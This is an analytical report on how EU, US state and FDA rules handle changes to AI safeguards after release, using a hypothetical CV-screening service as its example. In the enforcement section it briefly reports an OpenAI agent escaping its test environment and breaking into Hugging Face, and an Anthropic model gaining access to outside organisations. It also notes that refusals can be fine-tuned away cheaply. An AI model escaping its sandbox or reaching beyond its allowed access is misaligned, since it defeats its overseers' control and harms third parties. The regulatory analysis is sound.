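Some duties apply even if no update is ever substantial. Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loop. The screening service has this kind of loop because the filter influences what recruiters see, and their reports then change the filter. If the filter wrongly removes experience that an applicant gained at a religious charity, recruiters may never learn of it and so cannot report the mistake.

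Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's life, and to use that data to check that the system still complies. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. That deadline is three months before the rules apply to providers of hiring systems.

### Whether "the filter will adapt" is specific enough

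Suppose the software company writes in its technical documentation that "the filter will adapt to user feedback". Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes determined in advance and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The company's sentence is almost certainly too vague, because it describes neither and nobody could use it to decide whether a particular update fell within the plan.

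How much more the company must write is debatable. The more sensible reading of "pre-determined" is that the provider must fix the limits within which the system may change. CERRE takes a similar view, and adds that changes beyond the limits set in the risk assessment could create new risks. A literal reading would require the provider to know the content of each change in advance. Article 43(4) would then have almost no use, because a learning system learns from data that does not exist yet and no provider could know what changes will result.

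An adequate plan for the screening service might allow the filter to add and reword rules for recognising references to health, religion and family plans, but never to drop one of those categories. It could require each version to find at least 97 per cent of such references in a fixed set of test CVs, with a separate minimum for each language. It could also limit how far the share of women among recommended applicants may move from the share in the version first assessed. The service would test every version before use and return to the last compliant one after a failure. The 97 per cent figure is only illustrative, but an inspector could check an update against a plan like this.

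Sangfor's release test comes fairly close, but it compares each version only with the previous one, so the filter could end up very different from the one first assessed. LiSA's confidence gate does not limit what a rule may permit, and SafeCoEvo checks only the format of its text edits before they take effect. A provider that used either LiSA or SafeCoEvo in a high-risk system would have to add its own limits.

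Providers also have to decide how wide to make the plan. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice, because a wide first assessment reduces the need for new ones when the system changes. A wide plan is harder to justify, since the provider has to show that the system complies everywhere within the limits. With self-assessment, though, nobody outside the company checks that evidence before the system goes on sale. Article 13 imposes some discipline afterwards by requiring providers to describe the planned changes in the instructions they give deployers. An employer told only that "the filter will adapt" has good reason to ask for more detail.

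### When another company makes the change

If a deployer, distributor or other third party makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk, Article 25 makes that party the provider. It takes on the provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment. (A separate test, based partly on whether somebody used a third of the original computing power, applies to modified general-purpose models.)

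The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but under the 2026 amendments it must still give the new provider the information, technical access and other assistance needed to comply. Where relevant, this includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The amendments also allow authorities to fine companies that don't cooperate.

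A company can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception could protect a laboratory that sells a general-purpose assistant, but it makes little sense for the software company, whose service is high-risk from the start.

Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies its model, tools or other parts to agree in writing on what information, access and help the supplier will give. The software company therefore needs such an agreement with both the laboratory and the guardrail supplier. The requirement does not cover tools released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. CERRE notes that Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, so a laboratory that forbids them might still have to help when its system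 becomes part of someone else's high-risk system.

The Act does not appear to require a third party to tell the original provider when it modifies a system. If an employer replaced the filter in the screening service, the software company could stop being the provider without knowing it. It might first learn of the change when the employer asked for documents.

The Act's wording does not settle who counts as the provider when a guardrail supplier's update substantially changes a high-risk hiring service. Read literally, Article 25 makes the supplier the provider of a service it has never seen, because a third party has modified the system. It seems more reasonable to treat the change as the software company's, since that company sells the service under its own name and chose to accept automatic updates. A good written agreement would require the supplier to give notice of each update and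 allow the software company to delay it.

An update can also affect a system that nobody has modified. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital program rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's provider recalibrates it under a plan made in advance, so the change is probably not substantial. But the second program may receive ratings unlike those its provider tested it on, which may make its alarms less reliable. The same could happen to the screening service if the laboratory's new biology classifier started blocking scientists' CVs.

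### Five changes to the screening service

The easiest case is a threshold that the employer moves within a declared range. Suppose applicants need a score of 70 out of 100 to reach the shortlist, and the provider, a software company, has assessed any cut-off from 50 to 80. If an employer lowers the cut-off to 60, the provider foresaw that change, so the change is not a substantial modification. But the provider must have assessed the range. If the settings page lets employers choose any number from 0 to 100 and the provider tested only 70, it has foreseen that employers will move the cut-off but has not shown that the results comply. Settings can also interact. Three settings with ten values each give 1,000 combinations, and testing each setting separately could miss a bad combination.

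It is less clear whether adding a new category to the filter counts as a substantial modification. The software company might also remove graduation dates, because they reveal applicants' ages. The purpose stays the same and the aim is to reduce discrimination, so on the Blue Guide's approach this is probably not substantial. But the model may have been using those dates to estimate experience, and without them it might rank some groups less accurately. The company needs to test for this before it can conclude that compliance is unaffected. A new category that rejects whole applications, such as those it flags as AI-written, would be much more likely to count, because it determines who gets considered and an error could deprive someone of an interview.

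The hardest case is when the filter retrains on recruiters' corrections. If the software company set proper limits in its first assessment and the new version stays within them, the change is not a substantial modification under Article 43(4). Without such limits, the answer depends on what the filter has learned. If recruiters' complaints taught it to stop hiding career breaks for parental leave, the recommendations could disadvantage mothers, which would affect compliance. Retraining that only stopped the filter from mistaking the town of Lourdes for a religious reference probably would not affect compliance.

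It is also unclear who made this change. The recruiters reported what they thought were mistakes, the supplier's software turned their reports into a new filter, and the software company chose to sell a service that works this way. An employer whose staff use the reporting button as instructed has probably not modified anything in the legal sense, so the software company should remain the provider. If the supplier combines reports from many employers, one firm's recruiters can change the policy that another firm's applicants face. If it keeps the reports separate, each employer soon has a different filter, and the software company has to show that its single assessment covers them all.

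Replacing the guardrail supplier will usually be a substantial modification if the software company did not plan for it. Even if the new filter is better overall, the company tested for discrimination and hidden instructions with the old one, and it cannot show that the service still complies until it repeats those tests. The replacement could also count as a new software architecture, which is one of the preamble's examples of a substantial modification. A company that expects to change suppliers could base its first assessment on what any filter must achieve, and plan to accept only filters that pass the same tests. If an employer replaces the filter without the software company's involvement, the employer probably becomes the provider.

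Switching off a safeguard has the clearest effect on compliance. If the first assessment relied on the filter to prevent discrimination, it does not cover the service without the filter. The change is almost certainly substantial unless the software company planned for it, for example by requiring a person to read every application while the filter is off. An employer that turns the filter off to save time would then become the provider.

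The software company could still have broken the law by supplying a service with an unsafe switch, even if the employer is responsible for what follows, because providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse before they sell a system. That duty limits how far the company could benefit from careless design, though it would lose its role as provider because it had not assessed what happened when customers used the switch. If the filter instead crashes for 20 minutes and applications go through unchecked, nobody has modified the system in the ordinary sense, and the more relevant rule is Article 15's requirement of robustness.

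Whether a changed filter counts as a new system can also depend on how the company tests it. Running the new filter silently beside the old one leaves the recommendations unchanged for applicants, but giving it to a small share of employers affects real applicants. CERRE notes that one could describe such a trial either as development of the next version or as use of a modified system, and in the second case a substantial change would need a new assessment before the trial began. The Act has a regulated route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration and normally the informed consent of the people involved, which would be slow for a filter that changes every week.

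### Small changes that add up

A company could also make many changes that are each too small to count, as with the filter that loses half a point a month and ends the year six points worse. CERRE's paper suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. It warns that this would add to companies' compliance costs.

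The existing text gives some support for looking at the total change. Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, so the natural comparison is with the system the provider first assessed, not with last month's version. The monitoring duty also covers continuing compliance over a system's whole life. A provider whose filter has lost six points cannot defend itself by showing that each update passed. But the definition refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that it covers only single changes. The provider would still have to restore compliance, but it might avoid a new assessment.

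The same paper recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that companies do not put off improving their systems. CERRE discloses that the series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which could benefit from that approach. It also states that the members bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. The argument about delayed improvements is reasonable whoever pays for it, and the periodic review would burden the same companies. But if the Commission adopted the lenient approach to single updates without the review, a self-updating safeguard could become very different from the assessed version before anyone had to reassess it.

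Providers of hiring systems have another year before any of this applies to them, but one rule that depends on safeguards is already in force. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed to produce such material if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation lists refusal training, prompt design, runtime guardrails and content filters among the possible measures. The ban applies whether or not a change is substantial or the provider planned for it. If an update weakens an image generator's filter too far, continuing to supply the system can be illegal from that day. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

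## Who answers for safeguards on general-purpose models

The test for substantial modification does not fit the general-purpose model that the laboratory in the hypothetical hiring case sells. The model never goes through a conformity assessment that a regulator could compare a later version against, and it has no single purpose that a change could alter.

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. Providers must generally keep documentation up to date for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Some models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP),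 the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work.

### A laboratory's own changes

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training on a huge body of data. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. A laboratory that retrains its model, replaces a classifier and rewrites the system prompt is still the provider of the same model, so it is clear who is responsible.

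The lifecycle rule requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. It has no checkpoint like the one that a substantial modification creates for high-risk systems.

Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this grace period to a model's whole lifecycle. Read literally, this would let a laboratory keep retraining an old model and still have until the 2027 deadline to comply, while a competitor's new model had to comply from its first day on the market.

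### When another company changes the model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider. The guidelines fill the gap with a measure of computing power. If the original training used C operations and the modification used M, the modifier normally becomes a provider when

M > C/3.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one without. The Commission chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily and because it grows with both model size and the amount of training data. It expects a modification this large to change the model in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily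 forward-looking".

An example shows how badly this criterion fits safeguards. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data (D). For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens,

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to become the provider, which means training the model on about 17 trillion more tokens. The table compares this with four ways of weakening the model's safeguards, assuming 10 million tokens (perhaps 10,000 conversations) for each one that involves training.

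| Change | Training compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the output filter | None | Zero |
| Rewrite the system prompt or the policy a guard model reads | None | Zero |
| Retrain a separate guard model with 1.7 billion parameters | About 10¹⁷ FLOP, none of it spent on the main model | One hundred-millionth, even if it counted |
| Fine-tune the main model to stop refusing | About 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Less than one millionth |

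The risk can still change enormously, as OpenAI showed when it tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to write exploits with and without the model's standard restrictions. If a customer found a way to remove those restrictions for everybody, M would still be zero.

### What "a significant change" adds

The European Commission's guidelines use compute only as an indicator. The underlying condition is that the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that trains the refusals out of a model able to help with biological weapons has arguably met that condition, even if it used very little compute. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick also reads the guidelines to mean that factors other than compute could make a change significant enough.

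There are also good arguments that removing a safeguard does not make a modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines also say that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" there is a significant change, so a significant change may not be enough. And when a provider asks the Commission to exempt a model from the systemic-risk rules, the Commission will not accept good safeguards as a reason, because it regards the risk as still present. A modifier could argue that, by the same reasoning, deleting a filter does not create systemic risk.

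That last argument is weaker than it looks. Whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk group is separate from how much risk it poses on a given day, and the Act's duty to reduce risk would make little sense if safeguards had no effect on it. A more serious difficulty is that the condition applies to modifications of the model, and a filter sits outside the model. A company that fine-tunes the refusals away should therefore take seriously the possibility that it has become a provider, while one that only switches off a filter probably has not, even if the effect on users is the same.

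The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications count together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original laboratory stays responsible if the modifier does not become the provider, even for changes the laboratory did not make. The guidelines do not address the point directly. The firm sees an exception where the modifier sells the result under its own name. It also points out that the Act does not oblige a modifier to tell the laboratory anything. It proposes a contract that requires customers to report modifications, allows the laboratory to audit them and makes customers pay any resulting fines.

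A contract can work when customers reach the model through the laboratory's servers, but it works much less well for published weights, which anyone can download and run without a filter. Laboratories that sign the Code of Practice discussed below promise safeguards that can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and must take into account how they release the model. A laboratory that publishes weights must therefore expect someone to remove the model's refusals, and judge before release whether the risk would still be acceptable.

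In the hiring case, a separate rule, Article 25, covers most of these changes, because the service is high-risk and anyone who substantially modifies it can become its provider. No such rule covers an ordinary chatbot built on the same model. If its operator removes the filter that blocks help with cyberattacks, the operator may be neither the model's provider nor subject to the high-risk rules, and the laboratory may not know that the filter is gone.

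### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that laboratories can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would need it. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign.

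A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications made over a model's lifecycle. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out.

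### When a laboratory must update its Model Report

Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the requirements for this report, which must include the system prompt, the topics the model should refuse, all the safety measures with their limitations, and any differences in safeguards between the versions on sale. The signatory must also explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, so the signatory can be much franker in it than in a public system card.

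The laboratory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds but does not list a weaker safeguard. Four of these are changes in the model's capabilities or tendencies, changes in how people use it, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that cast doubt on the original tests or suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

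Every Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and the laboratory must update the report if one of them occurs. How useful this is for safeguards depends on how specific the laboratory makes those conditions. It could write that its case for release fails if the biology classifier catches fewer than 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a fixed test, or it could write something so general that no particular change would ever meet it.

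The Code does mention weaker safeguards in Measure 1.3, which requires a signatory to reassess its safety framework (the document that sets out its general procedures) if those procedures may no longer be adequate. One example is when safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. This is a review of how the company manages risk, not an update to the report on one model.

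The general test for Model Reports should still cover a weakened safeguard whenever the justification relied on it. If a laboratory argues that its model is safe to sell because a classifier blocks help with biological weapons, switching the classifier off undermines that argument. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Changing a safeguard without weakening it would not normally require an update.

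Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 illustrate how much judgement this leaves to the company. The bypass that prompted the stricter cyber classifier of July 2026 may have undermined the case for release by showing that the earlier safeguard was weaker than Anthropic had assumed, though the new classifier itself did not. The narrower biology classifier of August would require an update only if the newly permitted questions materially changed the risk. Anthropic makes that assessment first, and outsiders cannot easily check it, because laboratories file Model Reports through a confidential platform, described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

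The deadline for an update depends on its cause. If the cause is "a deliberate change to a model", the laboratory must finish both the update and a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a reasonable amount of time after learning of the problem. The stricter deadline might not apply to a self-updating filter, either because a filter is arguably not part of the model or because nobody deliberately chose what it learned. The text does not settle this, but the better view is that the laboratory made a deliberate change when it switched on the automatic process, and should have assessed then everything the process was allowed to do.

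Regular updates leave a similar gap. Signatories must send a new version of the report at least every six months for their most capable models, but they can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. A laboratory could revise its filter every week without changing the model's weights, and the AI Office might not receive an updated report as long as no revision or series of revisions materially undermined the original justification.

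### Who would approve an automatic update

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis that the EU Publications Office released on October 28, focuses on this measure because it most needs clarification. The analysis compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. The table shows who holds each responsibility under the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient. The last column applies this arrangement to a classifier that retrains itself, which Measure 8.1 does not mention.

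| Responsibility | Who holds it | Role in an automatic update |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | Decides whether the company's overall approach is sound and reviews the cumulative effect |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products, who delegate to operational managers | Approves the process, its limits and its release tests, and manages any failure |
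| Support and monitoring | At least one executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Assesses the risk, watches for drift and challenges the owner |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Checks that the limits and tests work as described |

The owner is the best person to give approval, because ownership includes managing the measures that reduce risk. In practice, this would probably be a manager responsible for the classifier, acting under a head of product. Nobody can approve each version of a filter that retrains itself every day, so the owner would approve limits on the retraining beforehand and answer for whatever happened within them.

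This arrangement is weak because a head of product also wants customers to be happy, and customers complain about refusals. The chief risk officer is more independent but has no explicit veto under Measure 8.1. A cautious laboratory could require both to agree before anyone widens the limits or loosens a release test. Under Measure 8.2, the board must also make sure these people get suitable staff, money, computing power and information. A risk officer can monitor very little without knowing which version of the filter is running.

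Signatories must describe their division of responsibilities in their safety frameworks, which the AI Office receives in full. The AI Office can therefore find out which position is responsible for a process even if nobody approved the update that caused harm. But neither Measure 8.1 nor the laboratories' published frameworks require a signature each time someone loosens a safeguard.

### Enforcement since August 2026

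The Commission could not enforce any of these duties during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider. The software company in the hiring case could do so if the laboratory failed to keep its documentation current, although the Commission's summary of what that documentation contains does not mention classifiers.

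The Commission first used the new powers that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it turned to two sets of incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office considered the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient.

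More questions followed in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices matters most for safeguards, because a company can answer it properly only if it knows what its rules were before and after the change.

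The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, nobody has been fined under these rules, and no public case concerns a safeguard rewritten after release.

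The Act may not cover the two summer incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing, though lawyers disagree about this. The guidelines help the Commission somewhat, since they treat a model's lifecycle as starting at pre-training and expect providers to assess risk throughout development, but they cannot extend the Act.

Verification is another weak point, and a filter that changes weekly would make it harder still. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter similarly backed a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

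In Bovens's terms, the AI Office is nevertheless a forum that can impose consequences, which the readers of a system card cannot do.

### Disclosure rules in the United States

American law relies more on public disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

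SB 53 leaves large developers to define a substantial modification. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. This at least makes each company's definition public, so readers can compare them. One framework could count the removal of a major classifier, while another could count only new weights. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

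SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban may be more useful against quiet changes than the duty to publish reports. A laboratory that switched off a safeguard against biological weapons and went on advertising it could break the law even if it did not consider the model modified. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a customer that removes a filter counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used the required computing power for training, so SB 53, like the EU's one-third criterion, does not cover most such customers.

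Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It provides for an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the future of both laws depends partly on the federal government.

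The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29. Meta has joined the accord, so it could reach further than the EU's Code in that respect. An outside auditor could also examine how a company approves changes to its filters, if the terms of the audit allow it. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

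## How medical-device regulators approve changes in advance

California's law makes a laboratory publish a report when it substantially modifies a frontier model, but the laboratory does not need permission to make the change. By contrast, a medical-device maker in the United States needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement works well for a hip implant but badly for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

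The FDA authorises changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, listing the changes it expects to make later and explaining how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act uses a similar idea, but the FDA has worked it out in much more detail and has reviewed real plans.

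### From discussion paper to law

The FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans for AI in April 2019, in a discussion paper on medical software that learns from data. Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022 and applied them to every kind of device. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on December 4, 2024. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final text differed little from the draft, apart from a new title that covers all AI and not only machine learning.

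The FDA reissued the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on August 18, 2025, with the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the December text. The guidance is advice, and makers don't have to use a plan, but by law a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new application.

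FDA staff review the plan together with the device and must be satisfied with every change the plan lists. If they are not, the FDA can still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is about as safe and effective as an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. This rule limits gradual decline across the industry, because updates that the FDA never individually reviewed cannot become the standard for other devices unless the FDA later clears the changed version in a new submission.

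### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another brand of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

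The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. FDA divides it into four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker describes how it will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test cases away from the people and software doing the training. It also has to justify its reference standard, the best available method of establishing the right answer for each case, such as a panel of clinicians. The FDA asks what will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data, and what will happen if the maker uses the same test cases many times.
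- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies the parts of the software that may change and what triggers retraining, for example a set quantity of new data or a measured drift.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker fixes its measures, statistical tests and pass marks beforehand. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a change fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the change.
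- **Update procedures.** These cover how the update reaches users, what the maker tells them and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria for restoring an earlier version, but it does not insist on them.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include one change, then describes how the changes affect one another and what effect they have together.

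One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows this if the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays close to the original level. In symbols, the new version passes if

lower confidence limit of (Sₙ − S₀) > −z,

where Sₙ is the new version's sensitivity, S₀ is the original device's and z is the largest loss the plan allows. The false-alarm rate must also fall significantly. Because S₀ never changes, this test prevents the gradual decline that Sangfor's release test would allow.

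The same example shows how narrow a plan is. Suppose the retrained software can predict instability before it begins, which the old version could not do. Although this is an improvement, the maker would need a new application before advertising it, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

### Automatic updates and local versions

Manufacturers must state in their plan whether each change will be automatic or involve people. In FDA's webinar on the guidance (2025), officials confirmed that the policy covers devices that learn continuously. They said automatic changes are more complex to review. They suggested that manufacturers set clear limits on these changes and urged them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. The FDA has not specified which limits would be enough.

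US quality rules also require a maker to review and approve design changes and document the approvals. This is straightforward for an annual update, but for software that changes every hour, the maker would presumably have to approve the process and its limits beforehand, as a laboratory would with a self-updating classifier under the EU's Code of Practice.

Changes can apply to every device on the market or only to some. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings to work better for patients with a particular condition, and installs the new version only at relevant sites. The plan must explain which local conditions justify a different version, and the labelling should describe the version each site has. Each additional version is another one for the maker to test and monitor.

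### Labels and version numbers

The FDA recommends that the maker state on the label that the device has a plan for changes and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the maker should add to the label what it changed, what data it used, how it will inform users and how well the device now performs. The label should not describe changes the maker has not yet made. A public summary of the device should describe the planned changes, the tests and the required results, but leave out trade secrets.

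The plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorising the device. A device should have only one authorised plan at a time. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, because loosening a test can affect safety as much as changing the software. Few AI laboratories make a comparable promise about the tests a new classifier must pass before it goes into service.

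FDA also asks how users will see the version number when they look at the device's output, and whether they can decline an update. If old patient data are available, the maker should consider running them through the new version and reporting any clinically important differences. A hiring service could similarly rerun last month's applications after each change to its filter and report any important differences.

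### Changes outside the plan

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and the FDA will rarely accept one that changes which conditions or patients the device is for. In the FDA's examples, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions needs a new application before it can advise patients directly or use images from a heat-sensing camera. X-ray software that spots misplaced feeding tubes needs a new application before it can also look for collapsed lungs, even if it is equally accurate at both.

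A maker can also break the plan while making a listed change. In a second version of the ventilator example, the maker retrains the software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one it promised. The maker then needs a new application because the evidence no longer matches what the FDA authorised.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. The FDA can then seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. Skipping a planned change does not count as a departure, nor does making a minor change that would never have needed an application.

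The FDA approves the method for making updates in advance, so regulators might never examine a particular update. If the maker later applies for a different change, it must summarise the updates it has already made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether each was adequate. The maker must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it on file, and it must be able to show that it followed the approved method.

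### What authorised plans cover

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 such devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, had plans. Of the 28, fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology, and the makers came from nine countries. The final guidance came out near the end of that year, so the share may have risen since.

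Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker updated the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. The maker also checked that the new version did not perform meaningfully worse than the previous one for any subgroup of patients. The design is sound, but meeting the original targets does not guarantee matching the original device's results, which may have exceeded them.

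Fibresolve is a "locked" device, meaning it does not learn while in use. It is unclear whether any authorised plan allows continuous automatic learning. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised use fixed algorithms. The FDA's willingness to consider automatic learning may therefore have had little practical effect so far, and the 28 plans do not show that regulators have learned to supervise self-updating software.

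Another use of plans comes closer to changing a safety policy. Laboratories measure the concentration of an antibiotic that stops bacteria growing, then compare it with a "breakpoint" to decide whether the drug is likely to work. Experts revise these breakpoints as evidence accumulates. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a presentation of draft guidance for all types of device, cites an earlier policy that lets makers of these tests use plans to update breakpoints. An update can change the conclusion drawn from the same measurement, much as an operator can change a filter's decision by moving its threshold.

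### Generative AI devices

The FDA has not decided how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. At the 2025 webinar, officials said makers of these devices could submit change control plans, but the guidance contained no specific recommendations for them.

Sources differ on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, published in April 2026, states that the FDA had authorised none. In August, MedTech Dive reported that "most" of more than 1,000 authorised AI devices do not incorporate generative AI, which implies that a few do. Either way, there is very little experience of changing such devices after authorisation.

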